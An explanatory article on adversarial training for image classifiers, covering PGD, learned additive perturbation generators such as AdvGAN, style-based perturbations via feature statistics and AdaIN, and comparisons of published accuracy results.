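# Natural-looking adversarial perturbations in adversarial training: additive and style-based generators

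## What are natural-looking adversarial perturbations, and why train on them?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". Most are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. A network can label ordinary photographs very accurately and still fail when someone slightly alters a photograph to fool it. A natural-looking adversarial perturbation is an alteration of this kind that a person either does not notice or accepts as an ordinary property of the picture, such as film grain or evening light. Adversarial training includes altered pictures, with their correct labels, in the training data and makes new ones as the network changes. Researchers hope this will make the network harder to fool and more accurate on ordinary photographs.

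### One image, one classifier

A classifier receives a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph of a dog as a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. The true label, "dog", is $y$.

An evasion attack changes a trained classifier's input at test time, without changing the classifier itself, so that it returns a wrong label. The altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if a person would still label it correctly. According to *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020), researchers had long studied evasion attacks on other classifiers, and the same attacks on neural networks are called "adversarial examples".

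No formula computes what a person would say, so researchers use a distance instead. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) write the usual definition of an adversarial example $x'$ as three conditions: the classifier labels $x$ correctly, it labels $x'$ differently, and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attack may make.

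The distance is nearly always a norm of the difference $\delta = x' - x$:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes three commonly used values of $p$. $L_0$ counts how many numbers in the image change. $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, which can stay small when many numbers change a little. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

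### Projected gradient descent

Within the budget there are far too many possible pictures to try them all. The standard way of searching is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of adversarial training. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

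Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the true label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each value in the picture, the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value rises. The sign function keeps the direction and throws away the rate, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns the picture to the nearest point within the budget if the step has carried it outside. (The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss. On the loss itself the attacker climbs.)

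Suppose the red value of one pixel in the dog photograph was originally 100/255. With a budget of 8/255, it must stay between 92/255 and 108/255. Suppose also that earlier steps have brought it to 107/255, the step size is 2/255, and the gradient at this value is +0.003. The sign is +1, so the step gives 109/255, which is over the limit, and the projection sets it back to 108/255. A gradient of +3 would have led to the same result, and a gradient of −0.003 would have moved the value to 105/255. The same step updates the other 3,071 values in the same way.

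The fast gradient sign method needs less computation than PGD because it takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained on its examples overfitted to that narrow set and had no robustness against PGD. Training with PGD from a random starting point worked much better, and PGD also seemed to find images with about as high a loss as a gradient-based search can find. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This supports the idea but doesn't prove it. PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst loss within the budget, so a better search may still fool a network that resists PGD.

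### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$D$ is the distribution of pictures and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of pictures, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the altered pictures with their original labels, and updates the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the gradient at the worst picture and ignoring how that picture depends on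 $\theta$. Its assumptions do not hold exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss fell steadily anyway.

They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly, was 87.3%, against 95.2% with ordinary training. Robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly after a stated attack, was 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Robust accuracy can be interpreted only if the attack and the budget are known. For example, an attacker who may move each value by more than half the scale can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier can label better than chance.

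### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its defence, including the parameters, and can compute the gradients that PGD needs. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by the information they use. Some use the scores that the model returns for each class, some use only the label it returns, and some use nothing from the model. In the last kind, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes that they transfer to the target model. A gray-box attacker knows the undefended model but not the defence.

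Usage of "black-box" and "gray-box" varies. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD in three settings. Accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker computed the perturbations on the network itself, 64.2% on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on a copy with ordinary training only. They call the last setting black-box, though it fits the definition of gray-box better. The 86.0% result is weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker.

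The order of those figures is also a check on the experiment, since an attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less. Some defences fail this check because of gradient masking, which *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes as denying the attacker a useful gradient without making the network's decisions more secure. White-box attacks that follow the gradient then fail, while examples made on another network still succeed.

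### Pixel distance and the eye

Adversarial training relies on a set $S$ that is supposed to contain the changes a person would not mind. Mądry and colleagues described the $L_\infty$ budget as a starting point and left better notions of similarity to future work. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice "reasonable but arbitrary". The reasoning is that digital cameras do not register changes below a certain size, but what a person sees also depends on how many pixels change.

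A picture can look the same to a person even when the pixel distance is large. If we brighten the dog photograph evenly by 30 levels, a person sees the same dog in better light. But every value has changed, so the $L_0$ distance is at its maximum. The $L_\infty$ distance is 30/255, nearly four times the budget. The $L_2$ distance is about 6.5, while an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows at most about 1.7. Slight shifts and rotations can produce even larger $L_\infty$ distances. Sharif and colleagues measured two adversarial examples made this way and found distances of at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. Training inside the small ball does not prepare a network for such changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations still fail on small rotations and translations, and argues that any single, easily defined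 type of perturbation is probably not enough.

A small distance is not always sufficient either, though the size of the budget matters a great deal here. Sharif and colleagues altered images within budgets used in earlier work, aiming to mislead people as well as networks, and asked 399 participants in three studies to label these or other versions of the same images. When about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits were changed by hand, participants were right 3% of the time, compared with 95% for the unaltered digits. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they were right 57% of the time at an $L_2$ distance of 6, compared with 93% for the originals, and 36% of the time at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1, compared with 91%.

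That last budget is about 25/255, three times the usual 8/255, and even the attacks designed to be inconspicuous brought participants down to 79%. So the study does not show that 8/255 is too generous, and the paper concedes that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) calls a norm bound sufficient but not necessary for deceiving the eye. Sufficiency probably holds for very small budgets but not for norm bounds in general. Goodfellow gives a simpler example with handwritten digits, in which a digit can be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself under $L_0$, $L_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes) and $L_2$ alike.

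### Dropping the pixel budget

An adversarial example that need not stay within a small pixel distance of an original image is an unrestricted adversarial example. The name is a little misleading, because something still has to stop the attacker from replacing the dog with a truck. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, give a formula that shows where the restriction goes:

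$$\max_{a\in A} L\big[f^{-1}(a(f(x))),\, y\big]$$

An encoder $f$ turns the picture into features, which are the internal activations of a network. A function $a$ from an allowed set $A$ alters the features, and a decoder $f^{-1}$ turns the result back into a picture. If the encoder and decoder leave their input unchanged and $a$ adds a small $\delta$, this is the ordinary pixel attack. Otherwise, the set $A$ limits the attack instead of a bound on pixel changes, and how natural the pictures look depends on how well $A$ is chosen. Tests with people are then needed to check this, because pixel distance no longer shows whether the pictures look natural.

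### Additive and style-based perturbations

Most natural-looking perturbations in the research literature are either additive or style-based. An additive perturbation is a pattern of noise added to the picture. On the dog photograph, it might be a faint speckle that changes pixels by a few brightness levels and looks like sensor grain, if it is visible at all. PGD computes a new pattern for each picture, but a network can also learn to produce one directly. A style perturbation changes colour, texture, lighting or something similar, and is meant to keep the dog recognisable as a dog. Xu and colleagues give the examples of vivid versus pale colours and sharp versus blurred outlines. They argue that a network picks up many such secondary features in training and may rely on them too heavily, while people hardly attend to them.

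"Additive" and "style-based" each have two meanings, which causes confusion between papers. "Additive" usually means that the perturbation is added to an image's pixels. But StyleGAN, a neural network that generates realistic images, also has noise inputs. Poursaeed and colleagues describe the generator as taking in images of random noise at each layer, scaling them, and adding them to its internal activations. An attacker who alters this noise is adding a perturbation to the activations instead of the pixels, which changes the image's fine detail rather than covering it with speckle.

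"Style" can refer to feature statistics, meaning the mean and standard deviation of each channel (one of the parallel feature maps that a layer computes) in a network's internal activations. Xu and colleagues change these statistics but keep the pattern of activations within each channel, which they take to carry the content. "Style" can also refer to StyleGAN's style variables, the inputs that set such statistics at each layer of the image synthesis. The two are closely related mathematically, but the style variables control more than the everyday word suggests. In a generator for bedrooms, some of them control the colours and materials, and others control the choice of furniture or the position of the camera.

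Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, extend the idea of a natural change further still. They use written instructions to make an image editor change the background, the weather or the surface material of an object. Using only the classifier's scores, they keep the edits that push it towards an error.

### Two aims for training

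The first reason to train on such images is to resist evasion. A network trained only against noise is vulnerable to an attacker who can also change the lighting. The second reason is that varied, correctly labelled images might be better training data, improving the network's performance on unaltered photographs as well. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, pursue both aims with images from StyleGAN.

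There is no general reason for robustness and clean accuracy to improve together. Clean accuracy is an average over unmodified photographs. The min-max objective counts only the worst perturbed version of each photograph within the budget, so a network can lower its loss by misclassifying some ordinary photographs that it used to label correctly. Protecting a whole region around each image also takes a more complicated boundary between the classes, and so a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained with PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks became accurate classifiers under ordinary training.

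Poursaeed and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, and found that PGD training gave higher robust accuracy under PGD while training on StyleGAN's images gave higher clean accuracy. Their network had 88.9% clean accuracy after ordinary training. PGD training lowered this to 81.2% and gave 56.7% robust accuracy under PGD. Training on StyleGAN's images raised clean accuracy slightly, to 89.5%, but gave only 39.4% robust accuracy under PGD. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the difference in clean accuracy to the training data, because PGD noise moves an image away from the distribution of real photographs, whereas a good generator keeps it close.

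That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The comparison also includes AdvProp, an earlier method that trains on pixel noise but normalises the activations for clean and altered images in separate layers. It reached 89.4% accuracy on clean images and 57.6% under PGD, so a network could combine clean accuracy with robustness, at least against this one attack.

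## How does a network learn to generate additive perturbations?

A second neural network, called a generator, can learn from many pictures what kind of pattern makes the classifier err. It can then produce a pattern for a new picture in one pass, whereas PGD has to start over on every picture.

The generator $G$ usually reads the picture $x$ and returns one number for each value in it. In many designs the last layer applies the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying the output by the budget $\varepsilon$ then gives a perturbation that cannot exceed the budget:

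$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, G_\phi(x)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the generator's parameters. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8, and the generator outputs −0.5. The change is −0.5 × 8 = −4, so the new value is 116. An output of 1 would give 128, the most the budget allows. PGD's projection step is unnecessary, although values near 0 or 255 may still need clipping to the valid range.

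In the simplest case, the classifier is fixed while the generator learns. The generator takes an image and outputs a perturbation, which is added to the image. The classifier processes the perturbed image, and a loss is computed from its output. The gradient of that loss is backpropagated through the classifier to update the generator.

### The terms of the loss

The fooling loss measures how far the classifier is from the error the attacker wants. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, the generator learns to raise the classifier's loss on the true label. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label $t$, the generator learns to lower the loss on $t$. The fooling loss alone does not keep the perturbation small or inconspicuous.

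Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, added a penalty on the distance between the original picture and the altered one:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \beta\, L_X\big(g_\phi(x_i),\, x_i\big) + L_Y\big(f(g_\phi(x_i)),\, r(f(x_i), t)\big)$$

The network $g_\phi$ returns the altered picture, $f$ is the classifier, and $L_X$ is the size penalty. $L_Y$ is the fooling loss, which compares the classifier's output on the altered picture with an edited version of its output on the original. The editing function $r$ sets the target class's score to 1.5 times the previous maximum, then rescales all the scores to add up to one. For example, if the classifier's top classes for a handwritten 3 are "3, 8, 5", the generator for the target 7 is trained to produce the ranking "7, 3, 8, 5". Preserving the order of the other classes was meant to keep the change to the picture small.

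A larger weight $\beta$ keeps the generator's output closer to the original image but makes it less likely to fool the classifier. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, one of Baluja and Fischer's designs made the classifier output the target label for 69.1% of the digits at $\beta$ = 0.010 and 95.9% at $\beta$ = 0.001. The digits looked less like the originals at the lower weight.

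Those MNIST networks redrew the whole digit. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Baluja and Fischer also trained networks that only add a perturbation. These preserved more of the photograph but fooled the classifier less often. They also tended to add nearly the same pattern in the same place on every photograph, often along the edges or in a corner. One network with the target "soccer ball" learned to add part of a faint soccer ball to every photograph. Penalizing distance evidently doesn't make a perturbation look natural.

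AdvGAN, a method from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, adds a third network to deal with this. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones, and the generator learns to defeat it. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator of images and a discriminator train against each other. The full loss for a targeted attack is

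$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell_f(x + G(x), t) + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)$$

The first term of $L$ is the fooling loss. The last is a size penalty that is zero until the $L_2$ norm of the pattern reaches $c$, and then grows with the excess. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture $x$ is unaltered. The discriminator is trained to raise $L_{\text{GAN}}$, and the generator is trained to lower it by producing pictures that the discriminator classifies as unaltered.

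Xiao and colleagues removed loss terms one at a time on MNIST, keeping the same $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The attack success rate was 98.3% with the full loss, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% with a loss like Baluja and Fischer's. This is a little odd, because fooling the classifier should be easier when the images don't have to look realistic. Xiao and colleagues suggest that more realistic images may make better attacks. But the discriminator may have only helped training, and results from one dataset can't show which explanation is right.

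They also showed 50 people pairs of photographs, one original and one altered, and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered one in 49.4% of 500 trials, about what guessing would give. This supports the claim that the altered photographs look ordinary. It doesn't establish whether the discriminator made them so, because the perturbation budget was only 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, and there was no comparison with a generator trained without the discriminator.

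A generator can also settle on one pattern that works on nearly every image, and a classifier in training can learn to ignore it. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) describes a method called L2L-DA, which tries to prevent this with an extra loss term that encourages varied perturbations. The L2L-DA generator takes random noise, the image, and the classifier's gradient as input. Baytaş and Deb's own method gives the generator only random noise. They also dropped the tanh function, because they had seen it push most outputs to exactly −1 or 1, and clipped the perturbation to the budget instead.

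### Training the generator and the classifier together

A generator trained against one classifier may do much worse against another. Baluja and Fischer tested one of their generators on the classifier it was trained to fool and on four others. The generator produced the target label 82.5% of the time on the first classifier and between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time on the others. The rate was 15.7% on one that differed from the original only in its random starting weights. In adversarial training the classifier keeps changing, so a fixed generator would soon stop fooling it.

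Xiao and colleagues had the same problem in black-box attacks, where they trained AdvGAN against a copy of the target. With a copy trained on the target's outputs for ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against one network. The rate rose to 78.5% when they alternated between updating the generator and the copy, querying the target with each new set of altered pictures.

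Both early papers recommended learned generators for adversarial training, but neither tested them there. Baluja and Fischer proposed keeping a pool of generators and replacing any that no longer fooled the classifier. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained a single generator and the classifier together from the start:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

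This is the min-max objective with two changes. The classifier is also trained to label the unaltered pictures correctly, with equal weight in the experiments ($\lambda$ = 1), and the maximum is over the parameters of one generator instead of over a separate perturbation for each picture.

For each batch, Wang and Yu took five gradient steps on the generator and then updated the classifier. When both networks took one step simultaneously, the classifier tended to overpower the generator and then had no difficult examples to learn from. They also added the penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla_\phi F\|^2$ to the classifier's loss, where $F$ is the objective above. If this gradient is large, a small change in the generator can undo the classifier's latest improvement, and the two networks keep adjusting to each other without converging. The penalty moves the classifier towards parameters where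 this is less likely.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, compared generators that knew different amounts. The simplest read only the picture. Another read the picture and the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ of the current classifier's loss. Its training took three passes for each batch:

1. The clean pictures go through the classifier, and a backward pass gives the gradient.
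2. The pictures and their gradients go through the generator, which returns the perturbations.
3. The altered pictures go through the classifier. The resulting loss serves to update both networks, upwards for the generator and downwards for the classifier.

A two-step version applied the same generator twice, recomputing the gradient the second time. It works like a short run of PGD with a learned rule in place of the sign function.

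Baytaş and Deb changed the generator's objective from raising the classification loss to moving the classifier's internal representations of a batch of altered pictures away from those of the clean batch. Their generator turns a random vector into a perturbation and does not take the picture, the label or the gradient as input. The distance between the two sets of representations is measured by optimal transport, as the smallest total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The generator takes one training step to increase this distance and then produces new perturbations. The classifier then takes one step to reduce both the distance and the classification loss on the altered pictures.

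### Accuracy compared with PGD training

The table lists clean accuracy first, then accuracy under white-box PGD. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. MNIST is by far the easiest of the four datasets, which is why its perturbation budget is so large.

| Method | Data and $L_\infty$ budget | PGD steps in the test | Learned generator | PGD-trained baseline |
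|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yu | MNIST, 0.3 | 10 | 99.3% / 87.1% | 98.7% / 92.9% |
| Wang and Yu | CIFAR-10, 8/256 | 10 | 91.1% / 44.3% | 75.3% / 41.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues, picture only | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 20 | 94.5% / 0.01% | 87.3% / 47.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, with gradient | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 20 | 85.8% / 51.2% | 87.3% / 47.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, two steps | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 20 | 85.4% / 54.3% | 87.3% / 47.0% |
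| Jiang and colleagues, two steps | CIFAR-100, 0.031 | 20 | 61.0% / 31.0% | 62.7% / 23.8% |
| Baytaş and Deb | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20 | 94.2% / 57.5% | 87.3% / 45.9% |
| Baytaş and Deb | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 20 | 76.3% / 48.2% | 59.8% / 22.8% |
| Baytaş and Deb | SVHN, 8/255 | 20 | 95.5% / 60.5% | 90.7% / 41.4% |

Results conflict most sharply between two generators that take only the image as input. On CIFAR-10, with nearly the same budget, the classifier trained with Wang and Yu's generator kept 44.3% accuracy under PGD, while the one trained with Jiang and colleagues' generator kept almost none. Wang and Yu's five generator steps per batch and gradient penalty probably explain some of the difference, since they had found that the classifier overpowered the generator without the extra steps.

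Wang and Yu's evidence that their method beats PGD training on CIFAR-10 is weak. Their table shows their method ahead under PGD, but their text says that the PGD-trained network was the most accurate. Their baseline's clean accuracy of 75.3% is also far below the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported, though with a different network. Wang and Yu also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with four other generator set-ups, and all four were less accurate under PGD than the baseline, scoring between 33.4% and 37.7%. On MNIST and SVHN, PGD training gave higher accuracy under PGD. The dependable gain from their method is in clean accuracy.

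Giving the generator the gradient makes a large difference. On CIFAR-100, where Jiang and colleagues trained the baseline themselves, the two-step generator raised accuracy under PGD by about seven points and lowered clean accuracy by less than two. The lead held when they increased the test from 20 PGD steps to 100. They copied their CIFAR-10 baseline from Mądry and colleagues, so part of the gain there could come from other differences in training.

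Baytaş and Deb's lead on CIFAR-10 did not hold up under stronger attacks. Their network's accuracy fell from 65.2% under ten PGD steps to 57.5% under 20 and 48.6% under 100, while the PGD-trained network lost only about two points. Under 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which targets the gap between class scores, their network reached 27.5% and the PGD-trained one 46.5%. Much of their network's apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore came from testing it with attacks that ran for too few steps. Under the same Carlini-Wagner attack, their network stayed ahead on CIFAR-100 (38.3% against 22.9%) and SVHN (46.3% against 41.6%).

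It is also doubtful how much of this is due to the generator, because changing the classifier's loss affected accuracy far more than changing the generator's. When Baytaş and Deb retrained their CIFAR-10 classifier without the transport distance in its loss, but left the generator's loss unchanged, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 57.5% to 24.6%. When they kept the distance in the classifier's loss but trained the generator on the ordinary classification loss, accuracy was 52.0%.

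The comparison also includes feature scattering, which separates the clean and altered batches in a similar way but uses one gradient step instead of a generator. On CIFAR-10, feature scattering reached 90.0% clean accuracy and 60.6% accuracy under the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, more than twice the generator's accuracy under that attack. On CIFAR-100, the generator did better, with 38.3% against 30.6% for feature scattering.

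The strongest evidence for replacing a single gradient step with a learned attacker comes from a different training objective. Jiang and colleagues used their generator, which takes gradients as input, in adversarial interpolation training. This method perturbs an image's features in relation to a second image and also adjusts the label. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 90.4% to 91.7%, and accuracy under 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 61.7% to 73.5%. The Carlini-Wagner result is so far above the 50-odd per cent of their other networks that it needs confirmation with attacks designed for this defence.

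There is less evidence that the diversity term helps. Baytaş and Deb list L2L-DA at 78.9% clean accuracy and 39.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, both lower than PGD training. The figures come from separate papers, so the networks may differ.

These results are not enough to conclude that learned generators have overtaken gradient-based training. The strongest CIFAR-10 results came from methods that either gave the generator the classifier's gradient or changed the classifier's loss, and all of these comparisons date from 2019 to 2021. Generators are still used for attacks. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025) adapts AdvGAN to disturb a communication system, with random noise as the generator's input, but it provides no evidence about how well generators train image classifiers.

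### The cost of an attack and what a generator misses

Each step of PGD needs a forward pass through the classifier to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. With ten steps, plus another pair of passes to update the classifier, adversarial training takes about eleven times the computation of ordinary training. A trained generator makes a perturbation with one forward pass through its own network, without running the classifier. Xiao and colleagues found that AdvGAN made 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. These times exclude training the generator.

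In joint training, the generator's training time has to be counted because the generator keeps learning for as long as the classifier does. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found that one pass through the training data took 107 seconds with ordinary training and 1,311 seconds with ten-step PGD. It took 294 seconds with the picture-only generator, 618 with the generator that also received the gradient, and 805 with the two-step version. The picture-only generator gave no robustness, and the other two saved about 40% to 50% of the time PGD took. Single-step gradient methods such as feature scattering also avoid most of PGD's computation, so they are a fairer comparison for speed than PGD.

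The price of a shared generator follows from the objective. Every pattern that it produces within the budget is also available to an attacker who treats each picture separately. Wang and Yu write the two risks side by side, and they are related by

$$\max_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)), y_i\big) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i\big)$$

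The left side uses one set of parameters for all the pictures, whereas the right side uses the worst perturbation for each picture. A generator of limited size will miss some of these perturbations. A generator that takes only the picture as input has a further disadvantage, because when the classifier changes, its output for a given picture stays the same until its parameters are updated to match. The gradient gives the generator information about the current classifier, which may be why Jiang and colleagues found it so valuable.

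Wang and Yu see the weaker attack as partly an advantage. They argue that a black-box attacker can't tailor each perturbation to the classifier's exact parameters, so training against the hardest white-box examples lowers clean accuracy in return for protection that may not be needed. Their CIFAR-10 results partly support this. On PGD examples made using an undefended network, the generator-trained classifier was 79.5% accurate and the PGD-trained one 74.2%. But the generator-trained classifier's accuracy fell to 66.7% when the examples came from a second network trained the same way, so the advantage depends on the attacker not knowing the training method.

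Sharing a generator's parameters across images weakens its attack surprisingly little when the classifier is undefended. PGD reduced the accuracy of Wang and Yu's ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 91.6% to 1.3%, and a generator that took the image as input reduced it to 6.1%. A generator that took only the label as input, and so produced one fixed noise pattern for each of the ten classes, reduced it to 11.2%.

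A learned attack can find errors that PGD misses. Xiao and colleagues reported that a public MNIST network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD, was about 93.7% accurate under PGD and 88.9% under AdvGAN. Jiang and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10 for the classifier trained with their two-step generator. The generator lowered its accuracy to 52.7%, compared with 54.3% for 20 steps of PGD and 52.1% for 100 steps.

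### Does training on one attack protect against the other?

Hamm and Mehra (2017) trained classifiers against a gradient attack and against a learned attack in *Machine vs Machine*, then tested each classifier on both. The gradient attack was the fast gradient sign method. The learned attack was a small network that took the picture and its label as input, and they trained a new one to fool each classifier they tested. Their classifier training, like Wang and Yu's, penalised the classifier if the attacker could gain a lot from a small change. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from −1 to 1.

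| Training | MNIST, gradient attack | MNIST, learned attack | CIFAR-10, gradient attack | CIFAR-10, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.7% | 0.1% | 17.7% | 31.5% |
| Against the gradient attack | 91.5% | 4.4% | 53.8% | 39.3% |
| Against the learned attack | 89.1% | 99.0% | 22.5% | 73.4% |

On MNIST, a classifier trained on the learned attack also resisted the gradient attack, but one trained on the gradient attack had almost no defence against the learned one. Hamm and Mehra concluded that the two are different classes of attack, and that the learned class partly includes the gradient class. The CIFAR-10 results support only the first conclusion. Training on the learned attack raised accuracy under the gradient attack by less than five points, and training on the gradient attack raised accuracy under the learned one by less than eight.

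However, their gradient attack took only one step, and a classifier can overfit to single-step examples. Baytaş and Deb tested the stronger, multi-step kind of gradient training by training AdvGAN from scratch to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on seven-step PGD. That classifier's accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 85.0%. Under the same attack, their own classifier, trained on a generator's perturbations, fell from 94.2% to 72.4%. The PGD-trained classifiers also lost less accuracy on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

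Multi-step gradient training seems to protect well against learned perturbations within the same budget, while training on one generator protects less well, even against another generator. But a failed learned attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack, because the generator may have trained badly. Xiao and colleagues' success with AdvGAN on the public MNIST network suggests that a better-trained generator would produce stronger attacks.

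## How can changing feature statistics fool a classifier?

An attacker needs a numerical description of style to search for style changes using gradients. The mean and standard deviation of each feature channel provide one.

### Why a channel's mean and deviation describe style

Each channel in an inner layer of an image network is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly one feature, such as a yellow patch or a diagonal stroke, appears at each place in the picture. The mean over the grid measures how much of the feature the picture contains, and the standard deviation measures how unevenly the feature is spread. Neither depends on position, so shuffling the numbers within the grid would leave both unchanged, even though it would destroy the arrangement that forms an object such as a dog.

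This matches the everyday idea of style fairly well. We can recognise a painter's brushwork from almost any part of the canvas, but we can recognise a dog only if its ears, eyes and legs are in the right places. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) gives the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting with many such strokes has a high mean in this channel. If we give a photograph the same high mean in this channel but keep the channel's spatial pattern, we get the photograph's scene with the painting's strokes.

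The idea comes from style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. Early neural methods described style with a Gram matrix, which records the product of each pair of channels' values, summed over all positions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, proved that matching two Gram matrices amounts to matching two distributions of activations, with each position counted as a separate sample. A 14 × 14 grid gives 196 samples, and their order does not matter. They also found that matching only each channel's mean and standard deviation transferred style.

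Huang and Belongie tested more directly whether feature statistics carry style. Instance normalization, a layer that sets the mean and standard deviation of each channel separately for each picture, was known to help networks learn style transfer. One explanation was that it removes differences in contrast. But when they gave all the training pictures the same contrast, the layer helped just as much. When they gave all the pictures the same style, most of the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the statistics carry information about style beyond contrast.

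### Adaptive instance normalization

Adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN, takes the features $x$ of a content picture and the features $y$ of a style picture. For each channel it computes

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\left(\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right) + \mu(y)$$

where $\mu$ is the channel's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The fraction removes the content picture's own statistics and leaves only the pattern of high and low values. The formula then stretches this pattern to the style picture's deviation and shifts it to the style picture's mean. AdaIN has no parameters to learn.

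For example, suppose a channel of the content picture has four positions with values 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is about 1.87. If the same channel of the style picture has a mean of 10 and twice the standard deviation, AdaIN returns 6, 8, 10 and 16. The largest value is still in the fourth position, and it is still three times as far from the mean as the second value.

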